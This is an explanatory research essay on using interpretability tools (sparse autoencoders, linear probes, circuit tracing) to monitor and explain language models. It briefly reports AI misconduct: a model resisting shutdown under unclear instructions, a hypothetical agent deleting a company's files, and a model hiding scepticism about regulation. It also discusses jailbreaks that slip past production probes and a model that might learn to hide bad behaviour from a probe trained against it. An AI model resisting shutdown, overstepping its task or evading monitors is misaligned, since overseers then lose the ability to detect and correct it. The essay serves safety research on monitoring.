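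The sparsity penalty explains absorption, as it explained the latent for "blue square". Let $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, so that "short" produces the activation $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. If the second latent points along $(d_S + d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct this activation by itself, with a smaller penalty than two separate latents would incur. The penalty for all other words is unchanged. Unlike the nine combinations, absorption needs no extra latents, so limiting the size of the dictionary does not prevent it. In a toy example with four features, the SAE recovered all of them when they fired independently. When one feature fired only when another did, the latent for the general feature stayed off whenever the specific feature was present.

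Absorption does not affect a linear probe with $w = d_S$. The absorbing latent has weight $1/\sqrt2$ and strength $\sqrt2$, so "short" scores 1, like any other word with an S. The dictionary still contains the information, and only a monitor that reads the main latent alone misses it.

Absorption is worse for a monitor than ordinary splitting. The same family of SAEs had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, and anyone who finds both can add their activations. Absorbed cases are scattered among latents for particular words, and they don't appear among the examples on which the main latent fires most strongly. Similarly, a latent for harmful requests could fail to fire on requests about phishing because the dictionary also had a latent for phishing.

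Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. This complicates the aim of enumerating features, because enlarging the dictionary to catch rare features can make its general latents less reliable.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

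A monitor can also combine several latents, with weights learned from labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this approach on a realistic task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the monitors on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

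They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe on raw activations can exploit any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas one restricted to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself. But the linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. Around 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

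They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which comes close to a direct test of the error bound. For the original SAE, using reconstructions lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions kept nearly all the information useful for monitoring familiar prompts but lost some that was useful for unfamiliar ones. Someone who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have judged it adequate.

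Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The SAE might have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, in which case a better dictionary would help. But harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of a few atomic concepts. Then no simple combination of a few latents would capture it, even if the SAE's latents were exactly the model's own concepts, so a canonical basis would not have fixed the method.

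The SAEs did help check the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied to raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

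The researchers imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and is then scored on test data, and they asked whether having SAE probes among the options improves that score. Picking the best result on the test data instead would favour whoever tried the most methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In a direct comparison with up to half of the labels corrupted, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

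On eight tasks with altered test data, logistic regression generally performed better than an SAE probe, partly because latents were narrower than their descriptions. For example, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French translation, where it did not fire on the phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that used a latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% against raw-activation probes that saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong alternative.

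However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at inference. When more is available, it recommends asking the model a relevant question and then probing its activations. It is also unclear whether newer SAEs are catching up. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a slight upward trend across eight designs, but it was not statistically significant. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found that probing with a few latents was the most reliable of the standard SAE measures tested, but even this measure had limited ability to distinguish variants of one design.

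None of this shows that models lack canonical features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might be only slightly better than raw activations as inputs to a probe, which is a reason to doubt that monitoring needs canonical features, whether or not they exist.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. A monitor for harmful intent starts with a known concept, while a study of which qualities make people click on a headline is meant to find one. The paper argues that the negative results for sparse autoencoders all come from the first kind of task and the positive results from the second. An "unknown" in this sense can be a familiar concept, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing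 that it predicts clicks.

Part of their explanation is that a reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation, so a probe on the original has more information to use. This is correct, since the SAE computes everything from the activation and can't add information. But a dictionary could in principle make the right answer easier for a probe to learn from a few examples, so the tests with scarce data were worth running. Peng, Movva and colleagues also don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and cite some newer positive results.

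The distinction fits the AuditBench case, in which latents about AI governance led an agent to a model's hidden scepticism about regulation, and the question-mark latent, which nobody had thought to look for. In practice, discovery often leads to monitoring. An SAE may suggest a concept that nobody was monitoring, and a designer can then collect examples of it and train a probe. Monitoring the concept then doesn't depend on the other entries in the SAE's dictionary.

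### Monitors in production

Having a second language model read every conversation is an effective way to monitor the first, but it can double the running cost. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. The probe they selected instead computes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest. But a long harmless prompt contains many such stretches, and a mistakenly high score on any one of them can cause a false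 alarm.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Purpose-built jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe taking the highest token scores (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Overall, the selected probe made slightly more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The results in the last column are discouraging, and the researchers do not claim to have solved the problem of adaptive attackers. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

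These probes depend on their random seeds, as SAEs do. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data, without having to decide which of the 100 was the true detector of cyberattacks. Selecting the best seed typically helped a little, and choosing a better design helped over ten times as much.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar 2026 system at Anthropic, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each leads only to a closer check. The two-stage design cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4, and combining linear probes with text classifiers then improved detection. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both companies have deployed systems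 that begin with a probe.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) presents a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, updates a running memory at every token, and can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply. It was compared with Kimi K3, a language model reading the same text, with both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 had only a written policy to go on, while the probe had learned from over a million labelled passages, so the labels explain at least as much of the gap as the activations do. Language models were still better at low false-alarm rates on single requests outside a longer conversation.

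The probe also flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%). At that rate, a million such sessions a day would produce about 5,600 false alarms, which helps explain why developers want a second stage.

### What the labels pick out

More labelled data kept improving the Beam probe, with no clear plateau at a million passages. But the labels also determine what the probe learns to detect. Many earlier monitors were trained with one label per conversation, which does not distinguish a harmful request from the polite refusal that follows it. Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe with conversation labels and with passage labels. Passage labels made it better at locating the harm, while conversation labels made it better at recognising that a conversation contained harm. These two notions of harmfulness suit different interventions, and neither is the correct one.

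A language model labelled the passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions. It left a passage unlabelled if its answers conflicted, and those passages were excluded from both training and evaluation. The 93.1% therefore applies only to reasonably clear cases, and many cases in cybersecurity are unclear because an attacker and a defender may type the same command.

A monitor can also detect its target concept accurately but miss a different kind of risk. An agent that uses software tools may do something unsafe through a series of steps in which no single message is harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that this kind of risk can be read from activations, but along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content. Moving along one direction barely changes the score on the other, so even a good probe for harmful content would probably miss the risk. To build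 a probe for it, someone has to recognise it as a separate concept and collect examples. Until those examples are available, neurons or latents with promising descriptions can serve as stopgaps.

### When the model changes

Even a good probe can stop working, because developers keep changing the model after training it. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the activation, and the probe's vector $w$ has length 1 and points the same way. The concept then raises the score by 4. If further training turns the concept's vector by 60 degrees, the concept raises the score by only 2. The model still represents the concept as strongly as before, but many cases may now score below the threshold.

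Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four concepts on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Finetuning did so in 43–54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.7. Across all updates, probes for personal information suffered a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish truly unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes.

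Most of the information remained in the updated models, and probes retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired once it had regained half of the loss or passed an AUC of 0.7. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes degraded after training on refusals, but not to a comparable degree after quantization alone. Describing activations by their relation to fixed anchors substantially reduced the degradation.

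A canonical basis would not prevent this, because finetuning produces a different network, in which the same concept may have a new direction. The designer would have to find that direction, and can do so without such a basis by using a few labelled examples or Duan's map.

A change that training makes because of the monitor would be harder to repair. If developers reward a model for keeping a probe's score low, it might learn to behave well, or it might learn to represent bad behaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but they tested only misuse by users. They leave open whether such probes would work on a model that was trying to evade them.

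## Explaining why a model acted as it did

After a monitor flags an agent for deleting a company's files, investigators will want to know why the agent deleted them. Suppose the disk was nearly full and the agent mistook the company's system for a test environment. Calling either of these a cause means claiming that the agent would have acted differently without it. Investigators can test this by changing the prompt or the model's activations.

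Investigators can explain some behavior without a feature dictionary. The DeepMind team, for example, found that unclear instructions led a model to resist shutdown. When the cause isn't evident from the prompt or the written reasoning, investigators have to look inside the model, and their explanation will then refer to units of some kind.

### How circuit tracing builds a graph

The best-known method for this is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) presented in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. The transcoder's latents can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. The researchers prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later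 one.

Replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the largest of these transcoders gave the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts the original got right without being very confident. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token they add back the error that the transcoder made on that prompt, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct influence of one latent on another becomes a simple product. If latent $s$ has strength $a_s$, its influence on a later latent $t$ is

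$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ measures how well the direction that $s$ writes matches the direction that $t$ reads. The influences arriving at $t$ add up to its total input. The result is an attribution graph, with tokens, latents and errors as nodes and these influences as edges. It can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

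For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed latents for that pair of digits, which feed latents for sums ending in 5. Other latents put the sum near 92, and the two paths together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" latents, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

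A graph can also miss the cause entirely. When Ameisen and colleagues requested malware using words with scrambled letters, the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Holding attention patterns fixed leaves a different gap. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had attended to option B but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

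### Why another dictionary gives another graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the latents of a particular transcoder, so a different transcoder gives a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer. On one prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. In place of that chain, the cross-layer graph had only latents at layer 1.

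The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may be wrong about the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. An experimenter could test this by removing the Copenhagen signal from a middle layer. If the per-layer graph is right, everything after that layer should weaken. If the cross-layer graph is right, the later layers should keep adding the signal, because they take it from a latent computed at layer 1.

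The explanation also depends on dictionary size. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no latent was active on all twelve, and latents became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Two investigators could therefore attribute the same kind of output to different latents. To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues group related latents by hand into "supernodes" and suppress or amplify the latents in each group together.

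This is also a concern when comparing models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared circuits in models of four sizes, using different types of transcoder, and acknowledges that differences between the circuits could in principle come from the transcoders. It therefore measured how often each replacement model chose the same token as the original. The smallest model's replacement did so 98.7% of the time, which the paper takes to rule out the problem at that size. But as Ameisen and colleagues warn, a replacement can match the original's outputs and still compute them differently.

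### "Blue and square" or "blue square"?

The coloured shapes show when changing the dictionary changes the explanation. Suppose a later part of the network scores the activation along $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$, and a higher score makes some output more likely. A blue square scores 2.

The graph built from the dictionary of six separate colours and shapes has two edges into the output, one from "blue" and one from "square", each with an influence of 1. The graph built from the dictionary of nine combinations has a single edge, from "blue square", with an influence of 2, because that latent has a strength of $\sqrt2$ and a weight of $\sqrt2$. An investigator using the first graph reports two causes of the output, blue and square, while an investigator using the second reports only one, the blue square.

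The two accounts are the same explanation at different levels of detail if every change the investigators care about gives the same result in both. One such change is turning the blue square red. In the six-latent account, "red" replaces "blue" and the score falls to 1. In the nine-latent account, "red square" replaces "blue square", and its influence on the output is also 1.

The nine combinations cannot represent a square with no colour, so the second account does not cover that case. Deleting "blue square" altogether brings the score to 0, which shows that something about the blue square mattered, but not whether it was the colour, the shape or both. To find that out, an investigator needs finer units.

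The accounts conflict if the second investigator takes "the blue square caused it" to mean that only the combination counts. Suppose everyone has looked only at blue squares, which score 2, and red circles, which score 0. Two claims then fit the data equally well: that blue and square contribute 1 each, or that the combination contributes 2 and the parts contribute nothing. A blue circle would score 1 under the first claim and 0 under the second. An investigator using the nine-latent dictionary can avoid this mistake, since the weight from its "blue circle" latent to the output would give the right answer. But that latent is inactive when the input is a blue square, and attribution graphs normally leave out inactive latents.

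Real models contain mechanisms that respond to combinations, such as the latents for "6 plus 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why addition needs them. A latent adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums use the same four numbers in the same positions and so give the same combined input. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the separate numbers, so an intermediate step has to respond to particular pairs. The separate numbers 6 and 9 and the combination "6 plus 9" are successive steps in one mechanism, and an explanation that left out either would miss something an experimenter can manipulate.

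### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even researchers who agree on the units may not reach a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and counted every interpretation that fitted the activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

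They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match causally by setting the neurons to their values from another input and checking that the output changed as expected under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. The same may apply to language models, which have a great deal to learn. But size alone does not seem to eliminate multiple explanations, since a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few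 layers.

All of these explanations used the network's own neurons as their units, so choosing neurons, or a canonical basis if someone found one, would not be enough to make explanations unique.

The counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe, the successful algorithms included "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The second is the same calculation as the first with some intermediate results negated, and both matched the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped between them.

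Other rival interpretations in that network make different predictions. Two interpretations of one circuit differ only in how they describe the output neuron, which receives input from two neurons, $p$ and $q$. One describes it as "not $p$", the other as "$q$ and not $p$". No input to the network makes $p$ and $q$ both 0, so the descriptions agree on all ordinary behaviour. If an experimenter forces both to 0, however, the first predicts an output of 1 and the second an output of 0.

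### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis tested so many spots that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, citing plausible findings from SAEs, circuit searches and other methods in networks with random weights. The paper comes partly from the same French research unit as the XOR experiments.

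Its own experiments use probes. A probe could predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model, even when BERT's weights were random. A random network still passes on a good deal of information about which words it received, so beating chance says little about what training has taught the model. A fairer test compares the trained network with many random copies. If $B$ copies undergo the same analysis and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

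$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

For example, if 7 of 100 copies do as well, $p$ is $8/101$, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. On film reviews, the test could not distinguish any of BERT's layers from the random copies. On parts of speech, it could distinguish only the middle layers. A third test, which predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, found structure in the final layers that random copies lacked. The probe's success on film reviews was therefore poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment, though BERT may still compute it.

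The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, such as what the model would do if a certain neuron were set to zero. If $M(q)$ is the model's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, then the explanation's expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(M(q),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

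where $D$ measures the difference between two answers. Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty, and if several explanations did equally well, they would report all of them instead of picking one. The paper shares the pragmatists' view that the right description depends on its purpose, but points out that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a comparison with random networks.

### Can interventions settle the matter?

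One reply is that an explanation should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, whatever units it uses. *The Dead Salmons* supports this with a small example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does the one containing only $B$. The two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity does not decide between them. But if the input is 0 and an experimenter sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead refutes the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, so only the explanation with both components predicts both results.

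Further interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but it is hard to choose which interventions to run. In this example the experimenter knew where the two paths were, whereas a large model may have backup paths that operate only in some contexts and hide the effect of removing a real cause. The 159 matches in the XOR network had also passed a causal test, so passing one kind of causal test does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits.

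Circuit tracing has predicted the effects of interventions moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents from the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influences in their graphs. When they compared whole patterns of change, the predictions were reasonably good one layer after the intervention and much worse many layers later. Their case studies were fairly lenient tests, because they usually changed several latents at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and checked only the direction of the change. In the addition example, suppressing "ends in 6" gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

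A test is more convincing if researchers say beforehand what result would refute their hypothesis. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan their rhymes. To count as planning, a model had to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation had to affect whether it wrote the word. The model could have failed either condition, and neither requires the representation to be a canonical unit.

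### Steering as a test of a latent's meaning

Steering tests one part of an explanation, the claim that a unit does what its name suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. Each method had to detect a concept in text and make the model write about it while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

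| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
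| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent made detection much better but steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best at detection and one of the worst at steering. An investigator therefore can't infer what a unit does from when it is active, yet researchers usually name the nodes of a graph by when they are active.

The problem was partly how the latents were named. Wu and colleagues used names from an automatic system that tends to miss abstract concepts, and they suspected that this hurt the SAEs' results. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead named latents by matching them to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as the LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. The latents mostly had the effects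 their new names implied, even when the researchers skipped the step of selecting latents for their effect on the output. However, the researchers tested only the best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, so the result shows that some latents have dependable effects, not that a typical one does.

A method can steer a model well without explaining why an incident happened. If amplifying a baseball latent makes a model talk about baseball, the latent can cause that behaviour, but something else may have caused it in a particular conversation. To find out, investigators have to rerun that conversation with the latent suppressed. Prompting performs best on AxBench and is often the best way to control a model, but it doesn't reveal which internal process produced the behaviour.

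### How much agreement an explanation needs

Investigators do not need a unique explanation, but rival explanations have to agree on the interventions that matter to the investigation. They must also agree with the model, since two accounts can share a mistake. Let $I$ be the set of interventions that matter, and suppose that explanation $e$ meets the condition

$$|S_e(i) - M(i)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } I .$$

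If a second explanation meets it too, their predictions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on any of these interventions, whatever units they use.

In the deleted-files case, the investigators might want to know what the agent would do on a real system or with plenty of disk space. One graph might show separate latents for "test environment" and "full disk", and another a single latent for "full disk in a test environment". If both correctly predict that the agent would leave the files alone on a real system, their difference does not affect the finding. If one predicts that a full disk alone would lead the agent to delete the files, the investigators have to test it on a real system with a full disk before they report a cause.

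Two accounts that place the same cause in different neurons may serve equally well for a report on the incident but imply different edits to the weights, so repairing the model can require closer agreement between accounts. But a repair may not need a full account. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses circuits of SAE latents whose faithfulness was only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's full performance on the task. Researchers still used the same approach to edit a model's behaviour successfully.

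This standard is easier for a dictionary to meet than reproducibility of its latents, because only the predicted effects have to occur. The units need to be only as fine as the interventions, so atomicity matters when someone has to change one part of a compound and leave the rest. Completeness matters only for the behaviour under investigation, and investigators have some warning when it fails. The error nodes in an attribution graph show how much of the influence on an output comes from parts of the activations that the dictionary did not capture. In the malware example, error nodes covered most of the scrambled request, so the researchers could see that they had no explanation of the refusal.

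## Showing that nothing dangerous remains

Before releasing a model, a developer might want to state that nothing inside it would lead it to sabotage its users' work. This statement covers the whole model, unlike an explanation of a single incident. Researchers proposed listing all of a model's features to support such statements, and the argument for needing that list is strongest here.

### What the claim requires

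Assume for now that reviewers can recognise any dangerous feature on a list. Showing that nothing dangerous remains then requires a dictionary that contains every dangerous feature, though it can leave out others, such as features for bird names or Latin grammar. In practice this relaxes the requirement less than it seems, because reviewers would have to know that whatever is missing is harmless.

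The dictionary does not have to be unique. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose triangles are dangerous and a developer wants to show that the network represented none in a batch of inputs. In the dictionary of six separate colours and shapes, the triangle latent stays at zero. In the dictionary of nine combinations, the latents for red, green and blue triangles all stay at zero. The two dictionaries have no latent in common, yet either supports the claim. The incomplete dictionary with no latent for triangles also shows no sign of a triangle, but it would show none even if every input were a triangle.

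Completeness is a demanding condition because a single gap is enough to break it. Suppose a model could contain 100 dangerous features, and a dictionary would cover each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it would cover them all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 .$$

A 95% chance of covering all 100 would require about a 99.95% chance of covering each one. By contrast, an auditor looking for one hidden objective is more likely to succeed when it leaves more traces, because finding one is enough.

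Independence is again a doubtful assumption. When each of 100 features has a 99% chance of being covered, the chance of covering them all is 99% if a dictionary always covers either all of them or none, but zero if every dictionary misses exactly one, chosen at random. The chance of full coverage also cannot exceed the chance of covering the feature least likely to be covered. If 99 features are always covered and a very rare one is covered 10% of the time, average coverage is above 99% but the chance of full coverage is 10%.

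### What larger dictionaries find

To test whether SAEs are complete, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding latent $j$ from the larger SAE changes the smaller one's reconstruction from $\hat{x}$ to

$$\hat{x} + f_j(x)\,d_j .$$

If the average error falls, the new latent adds information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented the same information, and the sum now includes it twice. Latents of this second kind can instead replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

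The researchers used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They could not test every combination of latents, so they sorted them by direction. In the GPT-2 SAEs, adding a latent to a smaller SAE usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest. Adding all of them cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest SAE had no similar latent. The smallest SAE's error was 22% higher where this latent fired than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the SAE that had the latent.

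Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If no latent from a larger SAE improved a smaller one, the two might have the same gaps. Training a second SAE of the same size would not have exposed the gaps either. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, so an auditor who checked only reproducibility would have accepted a dictionary that had no latent for "make sure".

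Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a large SAE are atomic. They trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Most of the meta-latents closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size.

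These decompositions accounted for 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. To test whether they made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It succeeded 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so "scientist" alone might often be enough to pick out Einstein. The remaining 45% of the variance could also contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment is good evidence that many latents share simpler parts, but it does not show that the latents are nothing more than those parts.

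Together, the two results show that enlarging a dictionary fills some of its gaps but also adds compounds and finer versions of existing entries, so reviewers have to read more entries for each new thing they learn.

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. In their tests, the best SAE size for detecting concepts with a few latents varied by dataset, which supports their advice to choose a size by task. That advice is sensible when the task has a score, but a developer who wants to show that nothing dangerous remains has no score for judging when the SAE is large enough.

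### What reconstruction error can hide

Average reconstruction error is not enough to provide that score. A dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly cannot have lost any information, but one with a small average error can still have large gaps. Suppose one coloured shape in a million is a triangle and the dictionary has no latent for triangles. Each activation has a squared length of 2, and the error on a triangle has a squared length of 1, so the dictionary still accounts for 99.99995% of the total squared length.

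Researchers often report the error through its effect on the model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss. If $L$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with reconstructions, and $L_0$ the loss when all the activations are set to zero, the share of "loss recovered" is

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L}{L_0-L} .$$

The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 score well on this measure at every size:

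| Latents | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The smallest SAE recovered 91.5% of the loss, although stitching had shown that it lacked a lot. The largest SAE had 128 times as many latents, but its squared error was still 42% of the smallest one's.

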